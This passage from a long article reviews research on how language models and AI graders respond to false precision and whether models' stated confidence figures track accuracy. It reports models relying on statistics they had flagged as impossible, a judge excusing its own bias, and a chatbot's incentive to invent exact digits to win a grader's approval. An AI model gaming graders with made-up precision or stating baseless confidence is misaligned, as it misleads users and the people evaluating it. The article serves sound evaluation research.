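In marketing and health, the impossible statistics did better than the valid ones. This is unsurprising, because a smaller p-value and a higher correlation look like stronger results to anyone who doesn't know the limits on their values. The investment scenario is the closest to false precision, since it is the only one about an interval that is too narrow. In that scenario, the impossible statistics recovered only about 30% of the extra influence.

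It was mostly the better models that discounted the impossible interval. In one version of the test, Pradhan and Goley asked only which source the model would rely on most. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the investment analyst in 94% of trials when the message had no statistics, 98% when it had the valid interval and 52% when it had the impossible one. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, chose the analyst in 51%, 92% and 76% of trials, so it still chose the analyst more often with the impossible interval than with no statistics. Because this version didn't ask for an estimate, anchoring on the analyst's figure can't explain the result.

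The table also shows that describing a method increased the analyst's influence more than adding statistics to the description did. Irrelevant jargon didn't have the same effect. In the investment scenario, the irrelevant version said that the analyst had "normalized against the cohort baseline with a heteroskedasticity adjustment", and this moved the estimates barely more than the figure alone did. Eriksson's graduates gave higher marks to an abstract with an irrelevant equation, so the models did better than people on this point. OLMo was a partial exception, naming the analyst as the most credible source in 78% of trials with irrelevant jargon and statistics, compared with 9% when the analyst gave only a figure.

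### Noticing a flaw and relying on the figure anyway

The models could often spot the flaw when asked to look for problems. Pradhan and Goley showed each model only the analyst's message, told it that it was a statistical reviewer and asked for any issues. All six models found fault with every message, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that named the actual flaw. The models named it in 95% to 100% of reviews of the interval, but in only 0% to 23% of reviews of the p-value. Five of them named the flaw in the correlation in 75% to 97% of reviews, while GPT-5.4 named it in 20%.

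The low score for the p-value may be partly the experimenters' fault. The analyst never mentions that the p-value came from rearranging the regions. A reader who used the reported estimate of 4.2 and its interval of 3.1 to 5.3 would place the campaign nearly six standard errors above breaking even, which under the usual approximation gives a p-value much smaller than 0.00003. The health scenario is better evidence that models fail to apply their knowledge, because most of them recognised the flaw in isolation but still gave the analyst more influence for it.

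In the four-way chat, the models' written reasoning seldom included doubts about the impossible statistics. An AI judge found such doubts in 12% to 29% of the investment trials, depending on the model, and in no more than about 6% of the others. (This analysis excludes GPT-5.4, whose reasoning isn't public.) Even when the reasoning in an investment trial did include doubts, the model still endorsed the analyst 48% to 77% of the time.

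In some of these passages, the model questioned the analyst's figures and then relied on them anyway. Claude Opus 4.5 called the interval "extraordinarily narrow" and the statistics unrealistic, then described the analyst's estimate as the most rigorous and answered 75%, the same as the analyst. Qwen remarked that the interval seemed "almost too precise", but assumed it was correct and also answered 75%. In a health trial, Opus suggested that the correlation of 0.97 might come from overfitting (fitting a model to noise), and later cited the same correlation as a reason to trust the analyst.

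A sensible reader could ignore the bad interval and still trust the analyst's method, because the analyst has 2,400 accounts, the partner has only a hunch, and the interval might be a typing error. But it is a mistake to trust the analyst more than if the message had contained no statistics. Citing the correlation in the analyst's favour is a clear example of this mistake.

The review and the chat also differ in two ways. The chat adds three other sources, and it asks the models for an estimate instead of asking them to find faults. The models may have missed the flaw because of the added sources or because nobody asked them to look for it. To test the second possibility, Pradhan and Goley added instructions to the chat. Telling the models to think carefully and be critical did not help. An instruction to verify that each source's statistics were consistent lowered reliance on impossible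 statistics in all six models, by 0.04 to 0.24, but it also lowered reliance on valid ones in all six, by 0.03 to 0.17.

The most detailed instruction was a checklist that named the checks needed to catch the planted flaws, such as comparing the width of an interval with the sample size. No developer would normally know in advance which checks to list, so this was a test of the best case. The changes that Pradhan and Goley report imply these values of the reliance index:

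| Model | Valid, no checklist | Impossible, no checklist | Valid, checklist | Impossible, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the checklist produces blanket scepticism instead of discernment, because every model that trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted the valid ones less. The two larger Claude models, Opus and Sonnet, and GPT-5.4 did trust both less, and Opus and Sonnet lost a lot of justified trust. But the gap between trust in valid statistics and trust in impossible ones widened in all six models. For GPT-5.4 it grew from 0.10 to 0.28, while reliance on valid statistics fell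 by only 0.04. Naming the right checks does seem to help models tell good statistics from bad ones, although it can also make them trust good ones less.

### What the models represent about a number

Pradhan and Goley also looked for traces of these judgements inside Qwen and OLMo. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a property of the analyst's message from the model's internal activity in one scenario, then tested them on another. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

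Probes for whether the method suited the task scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. Probes for whether a sensible method came with statistics scored 0.63 and 0.85. Probes for whether the statistics were valid scored 0.52 and 0.56, which is close to chance. During the chat, both models had a general signal for the presence of numbers, but no detectable one for whether the numbers made sense. This is roughly what we would expect if the models treated statistics as a sign of quality.

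When a model saw the message alone, the validity probes averaged 0.87 and 0.88. These averages overstate how well the probes did, because they count consistently wrong probes as if they were right. For instance, a Qwen probe trained on the investment scenario ranked the health messages backwards and scored 0.26, which was averaged in as 0.74. The probes may have learned to recognize certain strings of digits rather than what makes a statistic impossible.

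The models in these tests read sources and estimated a quantity, whereas a grader reads answers and decides which is better. Graders could do better, because an instruction to judge an answer is closer to the reviewer's task of looking for faults. A reward model could do worse, since it usually gives a score without writing out its reasoning, although in the four models where reasoning could be switched off, the failure to tell valid from impossible statistics was much the same with and without it. Even a grader that ran every check on the list would miss "1,847 dockers".

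### Graders that prefer concrete answers

Evidence about graders goes back to 2024, when Park, Jwa and colleagues, in *OffsetBias*, named "concreteness bias", an AI judge's tendency to favor answers that contain specific details (numerical values, citations of authorities and complex terms). They identified it by running several AI judges on existing tests, reading through the mistakes and guessing what had led the judge to pick the wrong answer. They kept a guess if most judges also did badly on further examples of the same kind.

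They then wrote a small test in which the wrong answer always has the attractive feature. It contains 14 pairs of answers, each shown in both orders, so guessing would score 50%. Neither answer is more than twice as long as the other, because beyond that point the judges' well-known preference for long answers seemed to dominate their choices.

| Grader | Type | Right answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
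| GPT-4o | AI judge | 93% |
| Llama 3 70B | AI judge | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 | AI judge | 61% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | AI judge | 43% |
| PandaLM | AI judge | 14% |
| FsfairX | Reward model | 100% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Reward model | 100% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | Reward model | 71% |
| Starling-RM-34B | Reward model | 57% |

Even in 2024, the best graders had little trouble with this test, while weak ones often chose the wrong answer. A small Llama 3 judge improved from 54% to 93% after Park and colleagues trained it on 268,000 ordinary comparisons of answers, before they added any examples aimed at the bias. If those comparisons had often rewarded empty detail, the judge would probably have got worse.

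The test is too small to support much more than that, since a single pair changes the score by seven percentage points. It also doesn't include the wrong answers with the details removed, so a judge that failed may have been unable to tell which answer was right. And because numbers are mixed with citations and technical terms, a low score doesn't show that numbers were the problem.

*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing comparison. It starts with pairs of answers, one objectively right and the other subtly wrong. A strong language model rewrites the wrong answer to appeal to a suspected bias, and the researchers count how many more mistakes the judge makes. A program also proposes biases to test by analysing the judge's explanations of its own errors.

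In Qwen3-8B, the program found what Lai and colleagues call accuracy bias, a preference for answers that look more precise even when the precision is false. Rewriting the wrong answers in this way raised the judge's error rate on 620 pairs from 36.7% to 46.4%. The rate rose by 11 points on questions of knowledge and by nearly 16 on reasoning, but only by 4 on mathematics and not at all on computer code. A judge can check mathematics and code by working through them, which may be why apparent precision made less difference there. (Another item on the list, numerical bias, sounds more relevant than it is. It is mostly about mistakes in the judge's arithmetic.)

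The rewriting model had to leave the final answer unchanged, so a wrong answer of 1,200 stayed 1,200, with more precise-looking reasoning before it. The experiment therefore tested something closer to the invented economic statistics that persuaded an evaluator in the study by Wen and colleagues than to the strike figure. A judge might well distrust a suspiciously exact answer but still be persuaded by exact figures in the reasoning for a round one.

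Length is a serious rival explanation. Rewriting the same wrong answers to appeal to a preference for longer answers raised the error rate to 43.5%, which accounts for most of the rise to 46.4%. Lai and colleagues also tested two other judges with wrong answers rewritten to exploit a mixture of biases, and error rates rose by 20.0 and 21.5 points. When they cut the rewritten answers back to the original length, the increases fell to 1.4 and 3.0 points. They take the remaining increases as proof that length isn't the only cause, which is fair, but about nine tenths of the effect had disappeared. The check probably exaggerates the role of length, because cutting an answer short also removes any persuasive material at the end.

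The labels also deserve some caution, because a bias counts as confirmed if the rewritten answers cause any increase in errors, however small. The 48 biases confirmed for the weakest judge include preferences for both complex and simple explanations. One judge could prefer each on different questions, but it seems more likely that almost any rewrite by a stronger model makes a wrong answer more convincing.

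### Made-up evidence and confident wording

Newer judges still have weak spots, and the differences between these are relevant to numbers. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three non-numerical cues by giving wrong answers fabricated academic references, assertive wording or professional formatting, while leaving the right answers plain or making them sound hesitant.

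| Right answer chosen | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer is assertive | 99% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong answer is neatly formatted | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| Wrong answer has fabricated references | 79% | 71% | 51% |
| Fabricated references, judge warned | 91% | 83% | 75% |

Apparent evidence fooled these judges, but confident wording alone hardly did. An exact figure resembles both. If graders respond mainly to the suggestion of evidence, invented figures should fool them much as invented references do. This is a guess by analogy, but the large gap between the effects of the two cues makes it worth testing.

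The warnings identified the cue before the judge chose. Yin and colleagues also had the judge criticise its own decision afterwards, but this helped less with fabricated references. Of the 106 cases that Opus 4.6 first got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and the self-criticism 28. In its self-criticism, the judge typically recognised that the reference was fabricated and the claim false, then concluded that its original judgement was unbiased. This is much like the case in which a model questioned the narrow interval but still endorsed the analyst.

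The gains from warnings may be overstated, because the suspicious cue was always attached to the wrong answer. A judge that rejected every answer with a reference would have scored 100%. The experiment with the analyst included valid statistics for this reason, and there the warnings reduced justified trust somewhat. A test of exact figures would also need to include valid ones, or judges could score well by rejecting every answer that contains an exact figure.

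### Marking down answers that are good enough

A judge could also push chatbots towards exact figures by penalizing rounded ones too harshly. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) used AI judges to score answers from 21 models to 10,000 factual questions, from 0 for correct to 4 for outright fabrication. A manual audit of 340 items found that 33.5% of the judges' scores of 2, for a moderate factual error, were too harsh, compared with 13.7% for human raters.

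AI judges can be too harsh on any kind of answer, but rounded answers are especially vulnerable. Suppose the answer key says 1,812 and a chatbot answers "about 1,800". A judge that looks for a match may mark this wrong, even though it is correct. If the judge rejects one in ten correct rounded answers, a chatbot that is certain of the rounded figure can expect to score 90% by giving it. The chatbot would score higher by making up the last two digits if the judge accepted the resulting near misses more than 90% of the time.

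The 33.5% can't go into this calculation directly because it is a share of the judges' harsh verdicts, and the calculation needs the share of correct rounded answers that receive a harsh verdict. Pairs of judges scoring the same answer also agreed less than human raters did, with a reliability of 0.37 compared with 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement, so some of the excess harshness is probably noise. Harshness would teach a chatbot to prefer one kind of answer if it fell mainly on rounded figures, but noise alone would not.

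### Graders that prefer vague answers

The clearest evidence in the other direction comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), who wrote a vague and a specific answer to each of 100 questions, mostly about research on language technology. Four reward models chose the vague answer about 61% of the time and disagreed with the majority of human raters on more than half of the pairs. Three AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also favoured vague answers more than people did.

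The preference for vague answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues found mostly doesn't conflict with a preference for concrete details, because their pairs compared broad, shallow answers with narrow, deep ones. A language model first rewrote an answer to touch briefly on many aspects without giving enough detail about any of them. It then rewrote the result to go deeper into the single most relevant aspect, at about the same length. The instructions didn't mention numbers, and both answers could easily have contained none.

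In the published example, someone asks how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. The question is broad, so a grader might reasonably want a broad answer. The vague answer also has headings, while the specific one is ordinary prose, and in another part of the study the same reward models chose the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs. The vague answer's breadth and layout, rather than its vagueness, could explain much of the preference for it.

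The human ratings of vagueness are weaker evidence than the human ratings in the rest of the study. The questions needed expert knowledge, so the three raters were members of the research team, who knew what the experiment was about. They agreed well with one another, but having just written a definition of vagueness may have made them unusually alert to it.

The reward models' training data was also unusual, because it included a collection that Park and colleagues built to counter the biases they had found. In that collection, a plainer correct answer is preferred to a polished but wrong one. Park and colleagues warned that such data naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction, and a reward model trained to penalise impressive detail might come to favour vague answers. The training data can't fully explain the result, because the three AI judges showed the same preference, and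 nothing suggests that they had trained on the same collection.

The studies that found a preference for detail varied the detail offered as evidence for a claim. Park and colleagues compared a detailed wrong answer with a plain right one, and Lai and colleagues kept the wrong answer the same but made its support look more precise. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead varied how many topics an answer covered. A grader can favor broad answers and also favor claims that come with figures. Rewarding both would produce a familiar kind of chatbot answer, a long list of headed points with a percentage in each.

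Researchers could test whether graders favor vague answers for their breadth or for their vagueness. They would write a broad and a narrow answer to the same question, each with and without exact figures, in the same layout. If the figures raise both answers' scores by a similar amount, the preference is for breadth. If the figures lower the broad answer's score, some graders reward vagueness itself.

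Bharadwaj and colleagues also showed that such a preference can be changed. They took pairs of answers from the training data in which neither was vague, made the losing answer vague, and trained the reward models further on 1,000 of these pairs. The models then chose vague answers about 30 percentage points less often, and their scores on a general test of reward models changed little. The same method might work for needless digits, but if the exact figure lost in every pair, a reward model would learn to give lower scores even to exact figures that are well supported.

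### Testing a reward model in use

A reward model is much easier to test than a person. It gives the same answer the same score every time, unaffected by fatigue or by having scored nearly the same sentence before. Anyone with access to one could measure directly whether adding unsupported digits raises an answer's score.

The test needs two answers and two sources. One answer says that 1,847 dockers joined the strike, and the other says that nearly two thousand did. The prompt contains either a payroll that lists 1,847 strikers or a newspaper report that says "nearly two thousand". The reward model scores both answers with each source, which gives two differences:

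D_payroll = r(exact, payroll) − r(rounded, payroll)

D_newspaper = r(exact, newspaper) − r(rounded, newspaper).

A good reward model would have a negative D_newspaper, because the newspaper doesn't support the last digits, and a D_payroll of zero or more. If both are 0.2, the reward model scores the exact answer higher whether or not the source supports it, by a margin that corresponds to choosing the exact answer in 55 of 100 pairs. Subtracting D_newspaper from D_payroll shows how much the support affects this preference. The subtraction also largely cancels out quirks in how the model scores a particular string of digits, since the same two sentences appear with both sources.

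The question about the strike is only one example, and a reward model may treat populations, dates and prices differently. If the score difference between the two answers varies across questions with a standard deviation of one point, about 200 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2 points. Researchers should also score both answers without a source in the prompt, since reward models often have to score answers without one.

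A test of AI judges should show them each pair of answers in both orders, since many judges favour an answer because of its position. The exact figure should be the supported one in half of the pairs. For judges that can search the web or consult an answer key, the key should sometimes give a rounded number, to test whether the judge penalises an answer for being less exact than the key or accepts one that is more exact.

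A bonus for digits could still be harmless if other qualities outweigh it. To test this, researchers could have a chatbot write 16 answers to each of several hundred questions with known answers, have the reward model pick the best of each set, and compare the picks with answers drawn at random. If the picks contain more exact figures and a larger share of them are wrong, training against that reward model would probably encourage invention. If they contain more exact figures but a smaller share are wrong, the reward model is using exactness as a sign of knowledge, and that sign is often right. Independent researchers can run this test on reward models that anyone can download, but only the companies can run it on the private ones used to train the most widely used chatbots.

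## Whether the confidence figures that models state mean anything

Under the information view, a chatbot can give exact figures if it also says how sure it is. But if it writes "92% confident" regardless of what it knows, that percentage is a second baseless number. Researchers can test whether stated confidence matches accuracy more easily than they can test most claims about false precision, since they only need questions with known answers and a prompt that asks for a percentage. Small and large models have given very different results.

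### Where the 92 comes from

A language model writes its confidence the way it writes everything else. It gives every possible next piece of text a probability, picks a likely one and repeats. The 92 appears because it is likely to follow "I am", and nothing in the procedure looks up how often the model has been right about leases. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), which argues that other kinds of model should do numerical work, concludes that a language model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do.

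The stated figure could still reflect the model's internal confidence. Which continuation is likely depends on everything the model has computed so far, and that may include signs that it hasn't learned the answer. When a model chooses among options A to D, for example, researchers with access to its workings can read the probability it gave to its chosen letter. A model that has learned the answer may put nearly all its probability on one letter, while one that hasn't may spread it over several.

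In practice, the confidence a model states is only loosely related to its internal confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 openly available models on eight tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Across individual questions, the correlation averaged only 0.135. Cues unrelated to knowledge, such as approval or criticism before the question, could also raise stated confidence without bringing it any closer to the internal probability. But internal confidence can be wrong too, so a weak correlation doesn't show which of the two is inaccurate.

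It isn't obvious what a model's stated confidence measures. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) asked models separately how likely an answer was to be true and how firmly they could defend it. For deceptive answers, the second rating could be much higher than the first. A single confidence figure might reflect either rating or a mixture of both.

### A ten-answer example

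Suppose a model answers ten questions, writes "90% confident" beside each answer and gets six right. Calibration error measures how far the stated figures are from the results. Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, usually ten bands of ten points each, and compute

calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |average stated confidence − share right|.

All ten answers fall into one group here, so the error is |0.90 − 0.60| = 0.30, or 30 percentage points. A model that was right 90% of the time would get six or fewer answers right in only about 1.3% of such tests, so even this short test is fair evidence of overconfidence.

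The other measure is the AUROC, which describes how well the figures rank right answers above wrong ones. It is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher figure, with a tie counting as half. In this example, six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs, all of them ties, so the score is 12/24, or 0.5, the same as chance.

These measures can give conflicting results. The table compares the model with two others that also get six answers right, and adds the Brier score, for which lower is better.

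| Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten answers | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 60% for all ten answers | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 95% for the six right answers, 85% for the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 1 | 0.29 |

The third model has the worst calibration error but is easily the most useful, because anyone who has seen its record can read 95% as "right" and 85% as "wrong". The second is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help readers find the four wrong answers, which is the problem Yona and colleagues warned about. Relabelling the figures can fix poor calibration, but it can't separate answers that all carry the same figure.

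A model can also have a low calibration error simply because the questions are easy. If it always writes 99%, its error is the gap between 99% and its accuracy. That gap is 1 percentage point on a quiz where it gets 98% right and 69 points on one where it gets 30% right, although it states the same confidence on both.

### Small models are nearly always sure

Many models that fit on a laptop or phone behave much like the first model in the table. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked 1,000 trivia questions of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is the usual measure of its size). The model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers and got 57.2% right. Its confidence figures had an AUROC of 0.55. Cacioli reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and the usual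 training to follow instructions give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

The model's internal workings contained better information than its stated percentages. A measure of how widely its probability was spread over possible first tokens of its answer scored 0.70 on the same questions, and a probe that read its internal activity scored 0.81. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because Cacioli had fitted it to 2,000 answers already marked right or wrong, while the model had no such help with its percentages. Even so, the fault seems to lie partly in how the model turns what it has computed into a number, so training may be able to improve the percentages.

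Apple ships a model of about 3 billion parameters on its devices and lets outside developers build it into their apps. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested it on factual questions and found that its stated confidence averaged 98.8%. The calibration error was 70 points, which implies that about 29% of its answers were right. Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.47, where 0.5 is chance. Three other small models scored between 0.47 and 0.52. A developer who displayed the Apple model's percentages in an app would show users nearly the same number for every answer.

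Users could not have relied on other signs either. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier on 15 features that a user can see, including length, hedging, specific details and the stated confidence. It separated the Apple model's confident right answers from its confident wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found the largest gaps on hard questions. They tested five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each, so guessing would get about 10% right.

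| Model | Share right | Calibration error, internal | Calibration error, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16% | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23% | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26% | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29% | 0.19 | 0.61 |

On average, the models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. Llama's result is the most informative because its internal probabilities were spread sensibly over the ten options and were close to its accuracy, yet the confidence it stated was about 60 points too high.

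On four easier sets of questions, the stated figures were about as well calibrated as the internal ones and sometimes better. This is what one would expect from models that write a high number whatever the question, because high numbers are roughly right when the questions are easy. The overconfidence on hard questions also survived a change from asking for a decimal between 0 and 1 to asking for a percentage. (Sometimes there was no figure to score. With one wording of the task, Mistral gave a readable number for only one in 500 of its answers about whether a film review was positive.)

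Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that the effect of model size depended on training. Stated and internal confidence agreed better in larger models that had only learned to continue text, but the agreement stayed flat or fell with size in models that had also learned to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned models also had a higher average calibration error, 0.29 compared with 0.19.

### Ranges that ignore the number in the request

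Most tests ask the model for a percentage. Bahaj and colleagues supplied the percentage and asked for a range to match. A model might have to give two numbers that it was 95% sure contained the recommended number of doses of a typhoid vaccine, for instance. A sensible respondent gives a wide range when asked for 95% and a narrower one when asked for 60%. These are the shares of GPT-4o-mini's ranges that contained the right answer:

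| Questions | Asked for 95% | Asked for 80% | Asked for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 67% | 68% | 69% |
| Medicine | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| Company finances | 21% | 18% | 17% |

On general knowledge, the model gave much the same ranges whether the prompt asked for 95% or 60% confidence, so it was badly overconfident at 95% and slightly underconfident at 60%. Bahaj and colleagues also report almost no correlation between a range's width and the requested confidence. This is weaker evidence than how often the ranges contained the right answer, which barely changed with the requested confidence. The right answers run from single digits into the trillions, so if the correlation pools all the questions, as it appears to, a few enormous ranges could hide a real pattern.

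The widths of GPT-4o-mini's ranges still gave some information about which questions were hard for it, even though the ranges didn't contain the right answer as often as the requested percentage required. Relative to the size of the numbers, its ranges were roughly twice as wide for company finances, where it did worst, as for general knowledge, where it did best. The students in Yaniv and Foster's study also gave ranges that were much too narrow but wider where they knew less.

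When Bahaj and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini three of its earlier ranges for a question and asked for a better one, its hit rate on general knowledge fell from 68% to 59%. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a current frontier model.

### Larger models rank their answers better

The case for stated confidence goes back at least to 2022, when separate teams led by Saurav Kadavath and Stephanie Lin reported that models could express calibrated confidence under the right conditions. In 2023 Katherine Tian, Eric Mitchell and colleagues studied models trained on human feedback. According to Cacioli's summary, these models could state confidence that was better calibrated than their internal probabilities, but they were still overconfident when simply asked for a number. By contrast, the internal figures were better every time for the five small models on MMLU-Pro.

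Larger models now do much better, at least on trivia. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 questions from TriviaQA and had them give a confidence figure with each answer. The AUROC was 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Sonnet, with calibration errors of 3 and 5 points. Cacioli also used TriviaQA to test Gemma, whose confidence figures barely beat chance.

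Stated confidence was a worse signal than agreement among repeated answers, which Ellinger and Groh used, for Apple's small model, but a much better one for DeepSeek and Sonnet. On trivia, agreement among five answers scored 0.75 for the small model, while stated confidence scored 0.53. Agreement among three extra answers scored about the same for DeepSeek (0.77) and Sonnet (0.79), but their stated confidence scored much higher. All three extra answers repeated the original error in four of DeepSeek's nine mistakes and two of Sonnet's eight.

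With so few errors, each one has a large effect on the score. One more mistake made with complete confidence could have lowered Sonnet's score from 0.94 to as little as 0.83. A simple text match against the answer key marked DeepSeek wrong on 14 of the 100 questions, but when Meyer and colleagues read those 14 answers, they found that four were correct and one question was disputed. A correct answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence, so studies that skip this check probably make good models look worse than they are.

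They also kept each answer fixed and changed the wording of the question about confidence. One version asked for the chance that the answer was wrong, which they then subtracted from 100%. The figures changed by 4 to 8 points on average, depending on the model and the wording, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed the 80% line. An app that displays only answers above 80% would therefore show or hide some of them because of how its developer worded the question.

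*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 200 four-option questions that were kept private. Some need arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others are about the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel, or the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, which a model has almost no way to determine. Someone who guesses at random and states 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875.

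Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best scores of the 15 models, both 0.103. Five models scored worse than the honest guesser, although several of them had reasonable accuracy, because they so often stated high confidence in wrong answers. In every family, the larger model of a generation beat the smaller one. Recent models did not always score well. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model that was among Google's newest in the test, had the worst score, 0.367.

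The Brier score depends on how often a model is right as well as how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so part of the winners' advantage comes from being right more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence in every answer, its score would have been 0.827 × 0.173, or about 0.143. Its actual score of 0.103 is better, so its confidence figures did tend to be higher when its answers were right.

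A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues take as a sign that the best models match or exceed people. But the same calculation suggests that the volunteer was the better judge of individual answers. At the volunteer's accuracy of 70.5%, stating the same confidence for every answer would have scored 0.208. The volunteer's score was about half that, while Gemini's was a little over a quarter below its own constant-confidence score. (The accuracies given for the four kinds of question average 66%, not 70.5%, but using the lower number would widen the volunteer's lead.) One volunteer can't represent people in general, and it is easy to tell that one doesn't know an answer such as the colour of a kiosk.

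### The same percentage from different models

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six recent models on reading values from images of charts and tables.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 89.9% | 96.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |
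| Grok 4.6 | 88.7% | 94.1% |

Confidence percentages from different models are evidently not on the same scale. GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated, while Gemini had the same average stated confidence but made five times as many errors. Claude Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its average stated confidence was nearly nine points lower. A user who asked Gemini and Claude the same question and believed the more confident one would often have chosen Gemini, which was less accurate here.

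Gemini had also tied for the best score on ConfidenceBench, so a model that gives good confidence figures on written questions won't necessarily do so on pictures. The quiz is small, with 34 underlying questions in three versions each, and GPT-5.6 Sol got only three of its 102 answers wrong, too few to tell whether it was less confident in its wrong answers. In a harder test, the models had to find financial facts in a folder full of irrelevant documents. Sánchez writes that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. Several of the paper's conclusions depend on how its software marked the answers, so this result needs repeating.

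### Whether models act on their confidence

A model's confidence is more than a manner of speaking if it affects what else the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by giving models a chance to decline. They first asked GPT-4o 1,000 difficult four-option questions and recorded its internal confidence in each answer. Then they asked the questions again with a fifth option, not to answer. The lower the model's confidence had been the first time, the more often it declined. Confidence predicted declining about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or subject did.

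A correlation like this could have some other cause, so the researchers intervened. They measured how Gemma 3 27B's internal activity differed between questions where it was confident and questions where it wasn't, then added or subtracted that difference while it answered new ones. The model declined to answer 66.5% of the time when pushed towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time when pushed towards high confidence. It therefore has an internal signal that works like confidence and affects whether it answers.

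GPT-4o doesn't use the option to decline very well. Without that option, it got 63.7% of the questions right and 36.3% wrong. With it, GPT-4o got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, so it lost more right answers than wrong ones, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only about five points. GPT-4o was told in the prompt that some questions might have no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry, which must account for some of the caution.

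Stated confidence also helped to predict when a model would decline to answer, even after Kumaran and colleagues accounted for internal confidence. This held in all four models they analysed, which ranged from 27 billion to 671 billion parameters. Stated confidence was worse than internal confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4, so the stated figure has some connection to what goes on inside these models but measures it poorly.

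GPT-4o had trouble interpreting specific percentages, as with the ranges in the overprecision study. In another version of the experiment, the researchers told it to answer only if its confidence was above a certain threshold. According to their fitted formula, a model with 80% internal confidence that followed this instruction perfectly would answer at any threshold below 80%, but GPT-4o declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%. It did decline more often as the threshold rose, so it interpreted the direction of the numbers correctly.

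### What the figure does to readers

Readers start out trusting models' answers too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people questions with a model's answers and explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The participants' estimates were much further from the truth than the model's internal confidence, mostly because they overestimated how often the model was right. According to UC Irvine (2025), where Steyvers works, longer explanations made the 301 participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

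The team then rewrote the answers to begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", depending on the model's internal confidence. People trusted the answers more when the wording was more confident, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This gives some support to the information view, because readers do take in a caveat when it is brief and sits next to the answer. But the researchers chose the wording to fit the internal probabilities. If they had let a small model describe its own confidence, nearly every answer would have begun with "I am sure", and readers would presumably have believed that too.

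Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when the displayed figures are wrong. Their 126 participants guessed which of three cities a photograph showed, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and could then change their answers. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its displayed confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

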